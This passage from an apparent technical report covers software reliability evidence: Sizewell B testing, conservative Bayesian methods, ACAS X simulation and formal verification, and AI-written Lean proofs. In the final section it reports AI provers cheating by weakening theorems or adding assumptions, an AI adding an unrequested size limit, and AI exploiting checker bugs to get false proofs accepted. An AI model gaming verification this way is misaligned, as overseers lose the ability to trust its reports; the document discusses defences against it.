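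The operator, Nuclear Electric, at first claimed that the primary system would fail at most once in 10,000 demands. The regulator eventually accepted a safety case that relied on 1 in 1,000. The secondary system made this weaker claim easier to accept. Suppose a fault happens once a year and the secondary system fails once in 10,000 demands. If the two systems fail independently, both fail together about once in 10 million years. Independence is more plausible here than between two programs, but both systems could still depend on the same sensor or the same wrong assumption about the reactor. For rare faults that only the primary system covers, the weaker claim raises the calculated risk tenfold.

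According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the regulator would not consent to the software's use until Nuclear Electric had made an acceptable safety case. Part of the evidence came from static analysis, which examines a program without running it. Ward (1993) describes such an analysis of the finished software in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System*.

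Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a statistical test of a reactor's primary protection software. They do not name the plant, but the details match Sizewell B. The utility volunteered to test the software on 5,000 simulated emergencies without a failure, slightly more than the 4,603 needed to support a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence. The test was separate from the regulator's licensing decision, which rested on qualitative arguments. A claim of 1 in 10,000 would have needed about 46,000 emergencies without a failure.

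Littlewood and Wright considered what engineers should do if the software fails during such a test. If they fix the error and restart the same test each time, an inadequate program can eventually pass by chance. A program with a failure probability of exactly 1 in 1,000 per demand has a 1% chance of passing each attempt, so if the fixes don't improve it, it will probably have passed at least once after 69 attempts. Littlewood and Wright's rule therefore counts earlier failures and assumes that the fix brought no improvement. If the first failure comes on demand 1,000, the program must pass another 5,635 demands. If it comes on demand 4,602, the program must pass another 2,033. The rule does not allow for a fix that introduces a worse error.

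Engineers can put a failure rate for software into the plant's fault tree. Ashmore gives an example where an accident happens if a part with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 fails, or if software and its mechanical backup, which has a failure rate of 1 in 100, both fail. If an analyst gives the software an absurdly low failure rate, the single part seems to cause nearly all the risk. If the evidence supports only 1 in 100 for the software, the software and backup together contribute 1 in 10,000, ten times as much as the part. Too high a figure can also mislead. A research report for ONR found that analysts lacked guidance on best estimates for software, without which software failures could artificially dominate a plant's calculated risk.

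### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors usually know more about a program than its test results. They may know that a good team wrote it, or that similar programs have worked well. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge. But the usual method needs a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate before the test, and few assessors can justify so much detail.

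In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies only the part of the prior belief that the evidence supports, then reports the worst result across all complete prior distributions consistent with that part. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) prove the form of the worst case for a common type of prior belief.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to be 99% sure that it fails at most once in 10,000. In the worst case, the 90% sits at exactly 1 in 100,000, where a good program is as likely as possible to fail the test. The other 10% sits just above 1 in 10,000, where an unacceptable program is as likely as possible to pass. After n failure-free demands, the confidence that the program is good enough is:

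0.9 × (1 − 0.00001)^n / [0.9 × (1 − 0.00001)^n + 0.1 × (1 − 0.0001)^n]

This reaches 99% after about 26,600 demands, compared with 46,000 for testing alone. The saving depends heavily on the initial confidence.

| Initial confidence in 1 in 100,000 | Failure-free demands needed for 99% confidence in 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 51,100 |
| 90% | about 26,600 |
| 95% | about 18,300 |
| 99% | none |

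The figure in the first row is higher than 46,000 because the 99% here is the assessor's belief about this particular program, not a property of the test procedure. The last row shows how much the prior can matter, because an assessor who is already 99% sure needs no testing to make the claim.

Even with this method, a failure rate of one per billion hours is too low to verify by testing. An assessor who is already 90% sure that a program fails at most once in 10 billion hours would still need about 2.7 billion hours of failure-free operation, or 304,000 years, to become 99% sure that it fails at most once in a billion hours.

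The number of failure-free tests needed to support a reliability claim can depend heavily on the assessor's prior. An assessor who treats all failure probabilities as equally likely needs 4,602 failure-free demands to claim roughly a 99% chance of surviving the next 46. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) kept only the total probability that this prior gives to each of three ranges and let the distribution within each range vary. In the worst case, the requirement rose to 46,861 demands. The roughly tenfold difference comes from assumptions about the distribution within each range that nobody had justified.

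The worst-case result can still be too optimistic if the belief or the model behind it is wrong, for example if 90% confidence should have been 60%. The calculation also assumes independent tests, and Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can have a significant effect. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to tests that may influence one another.

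### A program that may be perfect

An assessor may also believe that a program is perfect, meaning that it contains no error that will make it fail on any demand it meets in service. The chance that a perfect program fails stays at zero however long it runs, whereas even with a small failure rate, the chance of at least one failure grows with operating time.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program is perfect but has no opinion about its failure rate if it is imperfect. After a million hours without a failure, the worst-case chance that the next million also pass without one is about 97%, compared with 50% under Littlewood and Strigini's neutral prior. For the next 100 million hours, roughly the life of a fleet of airliners, the worst-case chance is still about 90.5%, but nearly all of that comes from the assessor's original belief. A single failure would prove the program imperfect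 and reduce the worst-case chance to zero, because the assessor has set no limit on how badly an imperfect program might behave.

In 2012 Littlewood and John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International in California, applied the idea to systems with two channels, either of which can prevent an accident. Channel A is complex, and engineers test it to obtain a failure probability. Channel B is simple enough that it may be perfect. If B is imperfect, the model assumes the worst, namely that B fails whenever A does. This gives:

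P(both fail on a demand) ≤ P(A fails on a demand) × P(B is imperfect)

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. Confirming that rate by testing the whole system would take about 460,000 demands, compared with 4,603 to confirm A's rate alone.

The multiplication does not require the two channels to fail independently. Whether B contains an error was settled when its designers finished, so a demand that makes A fail cannot change it. Hard inputs therefore do not invalidate this calculation, as they did the one for voting programs.

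A formal proof can count in the risk budget by lowering the probability that B is imperfect. Even a machine-checked proof does not lower that probability to zero, because the specification or another part of the trusted base may still be wrong.

The same doubt can affect both channels. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the requirements for A and B contain a shared mistake that makes both fail on every demand. Adding this to the earlier result gives a total of about 11 in 100,000, of which the shared mistake contributes 10. More tests of A in a simulator built on the same requirements would not reveal the mistake. B can also cause harm by acting when it should not. An unnecessary reactor shutdown is usually safe, but a monitor that disconnects an aircraft's controls during landing may not be, so the budget needs a separate line for false alarms.

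The hardest number to defend is the 1% chance that B is imperfect. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the share of similar systems, verified in similar ways, that proved free of safety faults after extensive operation. The failure-free test formula requires 299 such systems, all without a fault, for 95% confidence that the chance is at most 1%. Few industries have that many comparable programs with long service records, and programs written with a new AI tool have no such records. Without them, the 1% is an expert's judgement, and the model can be used to calculate how much of the final claim depends on it.

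## Aircraft collision avoidance: computer-designed logic, simulated and formally verified

ACAS X is an aircraft system that detects an impending collision and tells the pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. To produce its decision rules, engineers at Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, specified how aircraft move and how bad each outcome is, and a computer calculated the best instruction for millions of situations. The mathematics dates from the 1950s, but engineers cannot check the resulting logic by reading it, which is also a problem with designs by modern AI. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, therefore expected certification to depend partly on showing that the method of generating the logic was sound.

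The older system, TCAS, uses rules that engineers wrote and adjusted over decades, and by 2010 engineers no longer knew the reasons for some of those rules. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) report in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable Operational Performance* that the most recent revision of TCAS took nearly six years, though it made only a few changes. Large airliners must carry a collision avoidance system, and a European Union (2025) regulation allows either TCAS or ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners. The regulation took effect on 10 March 2025, according to FlightGlobal.

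TCAS and ACAS X are each the last layer of protection, after the design of air routes and the work of air traffic controllers. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) puts the rate of mid-air collisions for jet transports at about one in 650 million flight hours, nearly a hundred times lower than in 1970. The world's jets fly about 75 million hours a year, so this rate means about one collision every nine years. It would therefore take decades of accident records to show whether ACAS X was better than TCAS, so the ACAS X developers needed simulations and proofs.

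### Calculating the best advisory

The engineers modeled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a penalty for each action in each state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Kochenderfer (2011) begins with a simplified version, in which the aircraft approach head-on and neither turns.

| What the state records | Range | Values on the grid |
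|---|---|---|
| Height of the other aircraft relative to one's own | −1,000 to 1,000 feet | 21 |
| Vertical speed of one's own aircraft | −2,500 to 2,500 feet per minute | 21 |
| Vertical speed of the other aircraft | −2,500 to 2,500 feet per minute | 21 |
| Time until the aircraft pass | 0 to 40 seconds | 41 |
| Current advisory and time until the pilot acts on it | | 23 |

Multiplying the last column gives 8.7 million states. Once a second, the system can stay silent, issue an advisory, or strengthen or reverse an earlier one. In the simplified model, the pilot responds to a first advisory after exactly five seconds, accelerating at a quarter of g. At other times the vertical speeds vary at random.

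The worst outcome is a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Kochenderfer gave it a penalty of 1. A first advisory has a penalty of 0.01, a reversal 0.01 and a strengthening 0.009, while each second without an advisory earns a reward of 0.0001. Kochenderfer chose these values "somewhat arbitrarily", but they determine how the system balances safety against nuisance alerts. Because the penalty for a first advisory is one hundredth of that for a near collision, an alert is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of a near collision by more than about one percentage point.

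Engineers find out how often near collisions occur only after the computer has produced the logic. If the rate is too high, they must change the costs or the model and rerun the optimisation. This differs from a risk budget, which starts from a limit on the harm.

The computer finds the cheapest action in every state by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the moment when the aircraft pass. If J is the lowest expected cost from state s with k seconds left, then:

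J(s, k) = the minimum over actions a of [cost of a in s + Σ P(s′ given s and a) × J(s′, k − 1)]

The sum covers every possible next state s′. Suppose that in state A, one second before the aircraft pass, the chance of a near collision is 5% without an advisory and 1% with one. (A real pilot could not react that fast, but the arithmetic is the same.) The expected cost is 0.05 without an advisory and 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 with one, where the second 0.01 is the cost assigned to the advisory itself, so the best action is to alert. In state B the chances are 0.8% and 0.1%. The expected costs are then 0.008 and 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011, so the best action is to stay silent.

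Suppose an earlier state leads to A 30% of the time and to B 70% of the time. The expected cost of waiting is 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.008 = 0.0116. If an immediate advisory would leave a 0.3% chance of a near collision, its expected cost is 0.013, so it is better to wait a second. The real table contains similar delays. When the two aircraft are at nearly the same height, it is often best to wait and see which ends up higher. This surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years.

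The computer stores the penalty for every action in every state in a table. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, report that a fuller version of the table took about 10 minutes to calculate on a desktop computer and filled about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system estimates several possible states from noisy sensor readings, weights each by its probability, and selects the action with the lowest average penalty.

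Errors in the model produce errors in the table. In Kochenderfer's simplified version, for example, the system never alerts in the last five seconds because the modeled pilot could not respond in time. A real pilot might, so the engineers later gave the model a range of response times.

The engineers also had to revise the costs. The first of nine versions that Holland and colleagues tested issued nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one simulated encounter it reversed its instruction ten times in 21 seconds and still did not resolve the conflict. The engineers raised the cost of a reversal and made the cost of a second one infinite, and the final version reversed about two thirds less often than TCAS. They were now using their judgement to set costs instead of writing rules, which made mistakes quicker to correct but their effects harder to foresee.

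### The risk ratio

The standard safety measure for these systems is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = probability of a near collision with the system ÷ probability without it

To estimate the risk ratio, Holland and colleagues used a statistical model built from nine months of US radar data to generate millions of encounters. They simulated the same encounters with TCAS and with ACAS X, adding sensor noise and a standard pilot response. The risk ratio was 3.60% with TCAS and 1.48% with ACAS X, a reduction of 59%. ACAS X also cut the number of alerts by at least half.

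Near collisions are rare even among encounters, so the simulations have to be very large. A set of simulated encounters that produces 10,000 near collisions without any system produces about 148 with ACAS X, and chance alone makes a count of that size uncertain by about 8%. ACAS X induced more than half of the near collisions that remained, meaning that the aircraft would have passed safely if the pilot had received no advisory.

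The choice of encounters and assumptions is a bigger problem than random error. In the 2012 article, Kochenderfer and colleagues gave TCAS a risk ratio of 8.96% and ACAS X 4.80%. A year later the figure for TCAS was 60% lower, although airlines were flying much the same TCAS. The simulated conditions presumably differed. The comparison between the systems was more consistent than either ratio, with ACAS X's risk 46% lower than that of TCAS in the first study and 59% lower in the second.

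A risk ratio is also only a multiplier, so a risk budget needs a baseline frequency to apply it to. If near collisions would otherwise occur 100 times in 10 million flight hours, for example, ACAS X would reduce them to about 1.5. Anyone using that result in a risk budget would have to justify the baseline of 100 and then estimate how many near collisions become actual collisions.

The pilot's response can matter more than the logic. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS told one pilot to climb but the pilot followed an air traffic controller's order to descend. The other pilot was also descending, as TCAS had instructed. If pilots ignore one advisory in ten, and an ignored advisory leaves the risk unchanged, the risk ratio for TCAS becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 3.60%, or 13.2%, and the ratio for ACAS X becomes 11.3%. The advantage of the new logic falls from 59% to 14%,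 though it might recover some of that if fewer needless alerts made pilots more willing to obey.

Better logic also does not help where a separate rule switches it off. In January 2025, a passenger jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Wagner's presentation to the NTSB, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), explains that TCAS warned the jet's crew of traffic about 20 seconds before the collision. It did not tell them to climb or descend, because designers had disabled those instructions below 900 feet during descent to avoid nuisance alerts. In a simulation of the accident, ACAS Xa gave the traffic warning eight seconds earlier, but it has the same altitude cutoff. Lowering the cutoff to 300 feet reduced the simulated risk of a near collision by more than 90%.

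### Proving which advisories are safe

Simulation samples encounters, so it can miss a rare one in which the table gives bad advice. To look for such cases, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, worked out a safe region for each advisory. If the other aircraft is inside that region and the pilot follows the advisory, no near collision can occur. They did not try to prove that ACAS X prevents every near collision, because two aircraft can already be too close for any manoeuvre to help.

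They assumed that the system knows both aircraft's positions and speeds exactly, that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed, and that the pilot's own aircraft does not turn or change its horizontal speed. They also assumed that the pilot starts to comply within a set delay and accelerates vertically at no less than a set rate, normally a quarter of gravity.

An example shows how these assumptions produce a safe region. Two aircraft fly level at the same height and approach each other at 1,000 feet per second. One pilot immediately obeys an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, and must be 100 feet higher before the other aircraft comes within 500 feet horizontally. At a quarter of gravity (about 8 feet per second squared), the climbing aircraft reaches 25 feet per second after 3.1 seconds. From then on, its height gain after t seconds is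 25t − 39 feet, which reaches 100 feet at about 5.56 seconds. The aircraft close about 5,560 feet in that time, so the advisory is safe if they start at least 6,060 feet apart.

A delay in the pilot's response considerably increases the required distance. Jeannin and colleagues allowed for a pilot who accelerates the wrong way at a third of g before complying. If this lasts three seconds, the aircraft in the example would have to start about 17,600 feet apart.

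Jeannin and colleagues then proved a theorem with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine separate decisions with continuous motion. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which reworks the proof, states the theorem in a form that amounts to this:

(valid constants and a safe start) → [(keep the advisory or choose a new safe one; accelerate; move), repeated any number of times] no near collision

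They described each safe region in two ways and proved that the two descriptions are equivalent. The first refers to every future moment of the encounter, which makes the theorem easier to prove. The second uses only the present positions and speeds, so a computer can evaluate it quickly.

The theorem covers any system that issues only safe advisories, but the design of ACAS X did not guarantee that its table would do so. To check, the researchers compared the table with the safe regions at all 648,591,384,375 points of its grid.

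| Result | Pilot responds after 3 seconds | Pilot responds at once |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory is safe, or no advisory would be | 97.7% | 97.6% |
| Counterexample: a safe alternative exists | 2.3% | 2.4% |

In one counterexample, the pilot's own aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute while another, 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher, is descending at the same rate. If both carried on, they would swap heights and pass about 1,000 feet apart vertically. A pilot who obeyed the table's advisory, "Do not climb", would level off in the path of the descending aircraft and pass within 67 feet of it. The researchers traced the fault mainly to a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began to improve that part of the system.

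In another case, the table gives no advisory when the aircraft are closing at 2,350 feet per second and the pilot is climbing at 10,000 feet per minute. If it gives one a second later and the pilot takes three more seconds to respond, the manoeuvre comes too late.

Neither percentage is a probability of collision. The 97.7% includes situations in which no advisory would work. The 2.3% counts grid points equally, although aircraft seldom reach some of them and the designers placed the points more densely where danger was greater. The 2.3% also includes advisories that ACAS X would have corrected in time, because the analysis required each advisory to remain safe even if the system never changed it.

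The comparison can also miss problems. ACAS X interpolates between grid points, so it can select an advisory in the middle of a cell that is not the best choice at any corner. The comparison also left out adjustments that the system makes in flight, such as those for nearby ground or for coordination with another equipped aircraft. One remedy the researchers discussed with the developers was to check each advisory against the safe regions in flight and replace any that failed.

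Later work relaxed the assumption that the other aircraft flies straight. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) treats the encounter as a game in which the other pilot can act independently and may make matters worse, perhaps out of confusion. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a manoeuvre that prevents a collision always exists. The proof does not establish that ACAS X would select that manoeuvre, which again has to be checked against the table.

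### Neural networks for unmanned aircraft

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns, and an early form of its table took up more than 2 gigabytes. Researchers proposed replacing the table with neural networks that approximate it in less than 3 megabytes. They trained 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft reach the same height. Each network takes five inputs, describing the distance between the two aircraft and their directions and speeds, and scores five advisories: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to either side. According to *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (2023), each network has 300 neurons.

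A network that matches the table at every grid point can still behave badly between those points. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University addressed this with Reluplex, a program that proves properties of a network for every input in a given region. Each neuron in these networks outputs its input, or zero if the input is negative. Fixing which neurons output zero reduces the network to linear equations, which computers solve easily. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex searches for an input that breaks the property and considers a neuron's two cases separately only when it has to. If it completes the search without finding one, it has proved the property.

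Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. Two required the networks to advise a turn when the other aircraft is close and directly ahead, either approaching or moving away more slowly. Both held on all 42 networks tested. A third property capped the score for "no turn", where a higher score is worse, when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 of 45 networks and timed out on the other four. A stricter property, that "no turn" should never be the worst-rated option in such cases, failed on 35 of 36 networks. Of the remaining six properties, each tested on one network, four held, one failed and one was undecided.

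Even proving every property of this kind would not show that the aircraft avoid each other, because each property concerns a single decision, and several reasonable turns in a row could still lead to a collision. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) therefore poses the harder problem of proving that, from every allowed initial state, the aircraft and its controller together never reach an unsafe state within a given time.

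In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) applied this test to the 45 networks. They divided the possible positions and speeds into small cells and worked backwards from collisions to find which earlier cells could lead to them. Even assuming perfect sensors, instant compliance with advisories and an intruder that flies straight, they found starting positions from which the aircraft collide. The networks were a research prototype, and the published standard for ACAS Xu instead uses lookup tables totalling about 5 gigabytes.

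Rounding can also invalidate a proof about a network. Most verifiers treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round the results, and verifiers often round in their own calculations too. In 2021 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used this to construct slightly altered images that an image classifier misclassified, although a verifier had proved that no alteration of that size could change the answer. Rounding errors are tiny, so in a collision avoidance network they would matter mainly where two advisories have almost equal scores. Engineers can guard against them by requiring a margin between the scores that is larger than any possible rounding error, or by proving the property for the rounded arithmetic.

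Verifiers have become much faster since Reluplex, which needed more than a day for some proofs. The best now answer nearly all the standard ACAS Xu questions within about two minutes each. Some cases remain difficult for particular methods. For example, the exact analysis in the 2023 paper timed out on three networks for the property about the worst-rated option. *UR4NNV* (2024) still uses the 45 networks as its test case, partly because few other networks come with such clear safety requirements. Leading tools can handle image classifiers with millions of weights, but usually only to prove that small changes to one image do not alter the answer. Proofs about a whole control loop are still mostly limited to small networks and simple models of motion. For larger systems, engineers often rely on statistical robustness tests, which sample disturbed inputs and give an error rate rather than a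 proof.

### What simulation and proof each found

Only the simulations weighted situations by how often they occur, so only they could show that ACAS X prevents more near collisions than TCAS. They also included turning aircraft, noisy sensors and changes of advisory, all of which Jeannin and colleagues had to leave out. The proofs could not supply the frequency that a risk budget needs, so the 15 billion counterexamples alone could not show whether ACAS X was more or less dangerous than TCAS.

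The formal comparison found faults regardless of how rare they were. If a flaw appears in one encounter in 10 million, simulating a million encounters has a 90% chance of missing it, but an exhaustive check finds it if it lies on the grid and within the assumptions. For the neural networks, analyzing the whole loop revealed collisions that the proofs about single decisions could not have revealed.

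*Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014) combines the two approaches through formal probabilistic verification, which calculates a probability from all the paths in a model instead of estimating it from a sample. This removes sampling error but not errors in the model. Jeannin and colleagues linked the two approaches more directly by sorting their counterexamples into types and turning them into test encounters for the simulator.

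## Software written by AI with machine-checked proofs

A proof that a program meets its specification covers every input, so it can support much stronger claims than testing. Until recently, such proofs were impractical for most engineers because experts wrote them by hand, which often took far longer than writing the program. AI can now write many of these proofs, and a proof checker tests whether they are valid. Most of the remaining risk is that one of the proof's assumptions is false.

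### How a proof checker works

Suppose a program uses a loop to add up the whole numbers from 1 to n, and its specification is that the answer equals n(n + 1)/2. To prove this, one can show that after k passes through the loop the running total is k(k + 1)/2. That is true at the start, when k and the total are both 0. If it is true after k passes, the next pass adds k + 1, and

k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1) = (k + 1)(k + 2)/2

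which is the same formula with k + 1 in place of k. The formula therefore holds after every pass, including the last.

A proof checker reads an argument like this in a formal language and confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. The checker does not have to find the formula for the running total, which is the hard part. An AI may find it by trial and error or copy it from a textbook. Nobody has to trust the AI, because the checker rejects the proof if any step is invalid.

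People do have to trust the checker. Most AI projects use Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Lean's chief architect, de Moura, argues that the trusted core, or kernel, should be a few thousand lines of code so that people can audit all of it. An online guide by ammkrn explains that the programs that search for proofs don't have to be trusted, however complicated they are. This matters because AI proofs can be too long for anyone to read. For example, Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long.

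An AI can also cheat without breaking a logical rule, by weakening the theorem, marking a gap as unfinished, or adding an assumption that makes the result trivial. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) prevented this by fixing the theorem statement in advance and using a separate tool, Comparator, to check for gaps and forbidden assumptions. Lean's official guidance recommends Comparator for high-risk cases, including proofs from "unaligned AI".

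Even a valid proof may describe a slightly different program from the one that runs. The proof above allows the total to grow to any size. If the real program stores the total in 32 bits, the total cannot exceed 4,294,967,295, and the program gives the wrong answer when n is 92,682. A proof about the real program must limit n and show that no intermediate total exceeds that maximum.

### Proofs by hand: seL4 and HACMS

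The best-known human-made example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that its 8,700 lines of C code met their specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including 9 spent on reusable tools and methods. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2 person-years. The proof holds only if the compiler, the hardware and some 600 lines of assembly code are correct.

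The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) then tested such software on real vehicles in its HACMS programme, which ran for about five years. Engineers on one project put seL4 underneath a Boeing helicopter's existing software. They could reuse seL4's proof instead of spending another 20 person-years on it. They also did not have to prove all of the helicopter's software correct, because seL4 kept the parts of that software separate. Professional hackers who started with control of the camera's software could not reach the flight controls.

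In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann cites HACMS as evidence that verified components can withstand sustained attacks, but adds that proof effort has "historically scaled poorly with system size". Ammann directs a British programme that funds AI proof tools to change this.

### How much AI can prove

In 2025 AI was much better at writing programs than at proving them correct. On VERINA, a set of 189 small programming tasks in Lean, OpenAI's o3 model wrote correct code for 72.6% of tasks and correct specifications for 52.3%, but valid proofs for only 4.9%, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). Success rates also varied by language. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave AI models specifications and asked for both code and proofs. At least one model succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus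 and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass much of the proof to an automatic solver, whereas in Lean the AI must do more of the steps itself.

Results improved rapidly in 2026. Ganguly and colleagues used Anthropic's Fable 5 model without extra training and let it split hard proofs among copies of itself, sometimes more than 300.

| Benchmark | Task | Earlier result | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
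| VERINA | 189 small programs | 4.9% proved | 100% resolved |
| NTP4VC | 600 proof tasks from industrial verification | at most 3% proved | 99.5% resolved |
| AEGIS | 2,000 statements about Rust programs translated into Lean | new in 2026 | 52.7% proved |
| Vero | 43 multi-file projects, code and proofs together | new in 2026 | 27 projects fully solved |

"Resolved" means that the AI proved either the statement or its opposite, so the first two rows slightly overstate the improvement. The Rust programs in AEGIS use fixed-width numbers, as in the 32-bit example. With 30 minutes per statement, the AI proved 84.1% of the statements about edge cases but only 31.0% of the statements that specify a program's full contract. An unproved statement might be false or just hard to prove.

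Large projects are harder because changing one function can invalidate proofs elsewhere. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, count a project as solved only if the AI proves every specification, since any unproved one could leave a bug undetected. Ten of the 43 projects were not solved by any AI agent they tested. The proof is usually harder to produce than the code. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) cites results showing that, on competition problems, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code 92% of the time but completed the proof only 14% of the time.

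If the AI fails to find a proof, engineers know they need other evidence. A wrong specification or a faulty checker is more dangerous, because the proof still appears to succeed.

### A verified compression library

The most substantial AI-written example with a published test of its weaknesses is lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude rewrite zlib in Lean and prove it correct with little human guidance. According to AI Engineer (2026), the work took about a week and produced 32,000 lines of proof. Compression is much simpler than an operating system kernel, but the contrast with seL4's 20 person-years is still striking. The main theorem amounts to this:

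decompress(compress(data)) = data, at every compression level, for all data smaller than 1 gigabyte

The plain-language requirement did not mention a size limit. The AI added one to make the proof easier. A later version, shown in Lean (2026), replaces this limit with a maximum that the user sets.

The equation is a weaker specification than it looks, because a "compressor" and "decompressor" that both return their input unchanged would satisfy it. De Moura reports that lean-zip also passed the original library's tests, and those tests are the evidence that it behaves like zlib. The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed, so it does not cover malicious files crafted by an attacker.

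kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, had another Claude agent attack the program by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of altered inputs to make it crash. In about 106 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the Lean code. It did find one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. A 156-byte file could make the runtime reserve about 23 bytes of memory and then try to read a vastly larger amount of data into them.

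The agent also crashed the part of lean-zip that opens archives, about which nobody had proved any theorem. That code used the file size stated in the archive without checking it, so a tiny file with a stated size of several exabytes used up all the memory. The fuzzing is good evidence that the proved code was unusually robust, but a crash in the unproved code affects users just as much.

### Where bugs in verified systems lie

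Proofs written by people have left similar gaps. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington examined IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

| Where the bug lay | Number |
|---|---|
| Interface between verified code and the unverified code around it | 11 |
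| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

The interface code sometimes made false assumptions about the operating system, the network or stored files. Fonseca's team built a tool to test these boundaries, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Ordinary testing is therefore still useful after a proof, and testers can concentrate on the parts the proof leaves out.

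Bugs in verification tools are rarer but can undermine many programs at once. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes fuzzing that exposed fifty bugs in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs. Fuzzing also found errors in commercial tools that chip designers rely on to approve designs for manufacture. Some of those errors could make a tool wrongly accept two designs as equivalent.

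Lean's kernel had bugs of this kind too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar used AI to produce an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after receiving the report, according to their account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Six days earlier, they had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found using GPT-5.6.

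Independent checkers still reduce the risk, since a false proof has to exploit a different bug in each. But an engineer should not simply multiply their failure rates. A false statement has no valid proof, so an AI that keeps searching can succeed only by finding a fault in the checkers. A bug that would almost never affect a proof written in good faith may therefore become the most likely way for an AI to get a false statement accepted.

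A compiler error can undermine a machine-checked proof even when the proof checker's kernel is correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a mismatch in a Lean function that extracts part of a text. For one extreme input, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. A short proof could use both results to derive a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. Lean's list of assumptions showed that the proof relied on the compiler, so a careful reviewer could have rejected it. But running a compiled program always involves relying on the compiler, so the same mismatch could make a proved program behave differently from its proof.

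### Specifications that are too weak or wrong

A specification error is harder to find because a program can be proved to match a specification that is itself wrong. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports an example from security software that AI agents wrote in a language designed for verification. One component implemented FrodoKEM, a method of exchanging encryption keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. Its code always packed two bits into each number, which is right for the smallest version of FrodoKEM but wrong for the larger ones. Every proof succeeded, and so did the tests of the smallest version. Only tests with known answers for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

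Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of tasks that AI had solved. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. So in roughly a quarter of the successes, the AI had proved something different from what people originally intended. A safety project would probably have a lower rate, since AI had translated many of these specifications and nobody was going to rely on the programs. But expert review can miss errors too. Ye and colleagues reviewed their specifications by hand, then found several more errors when they let AI agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the supplied code was wrong.

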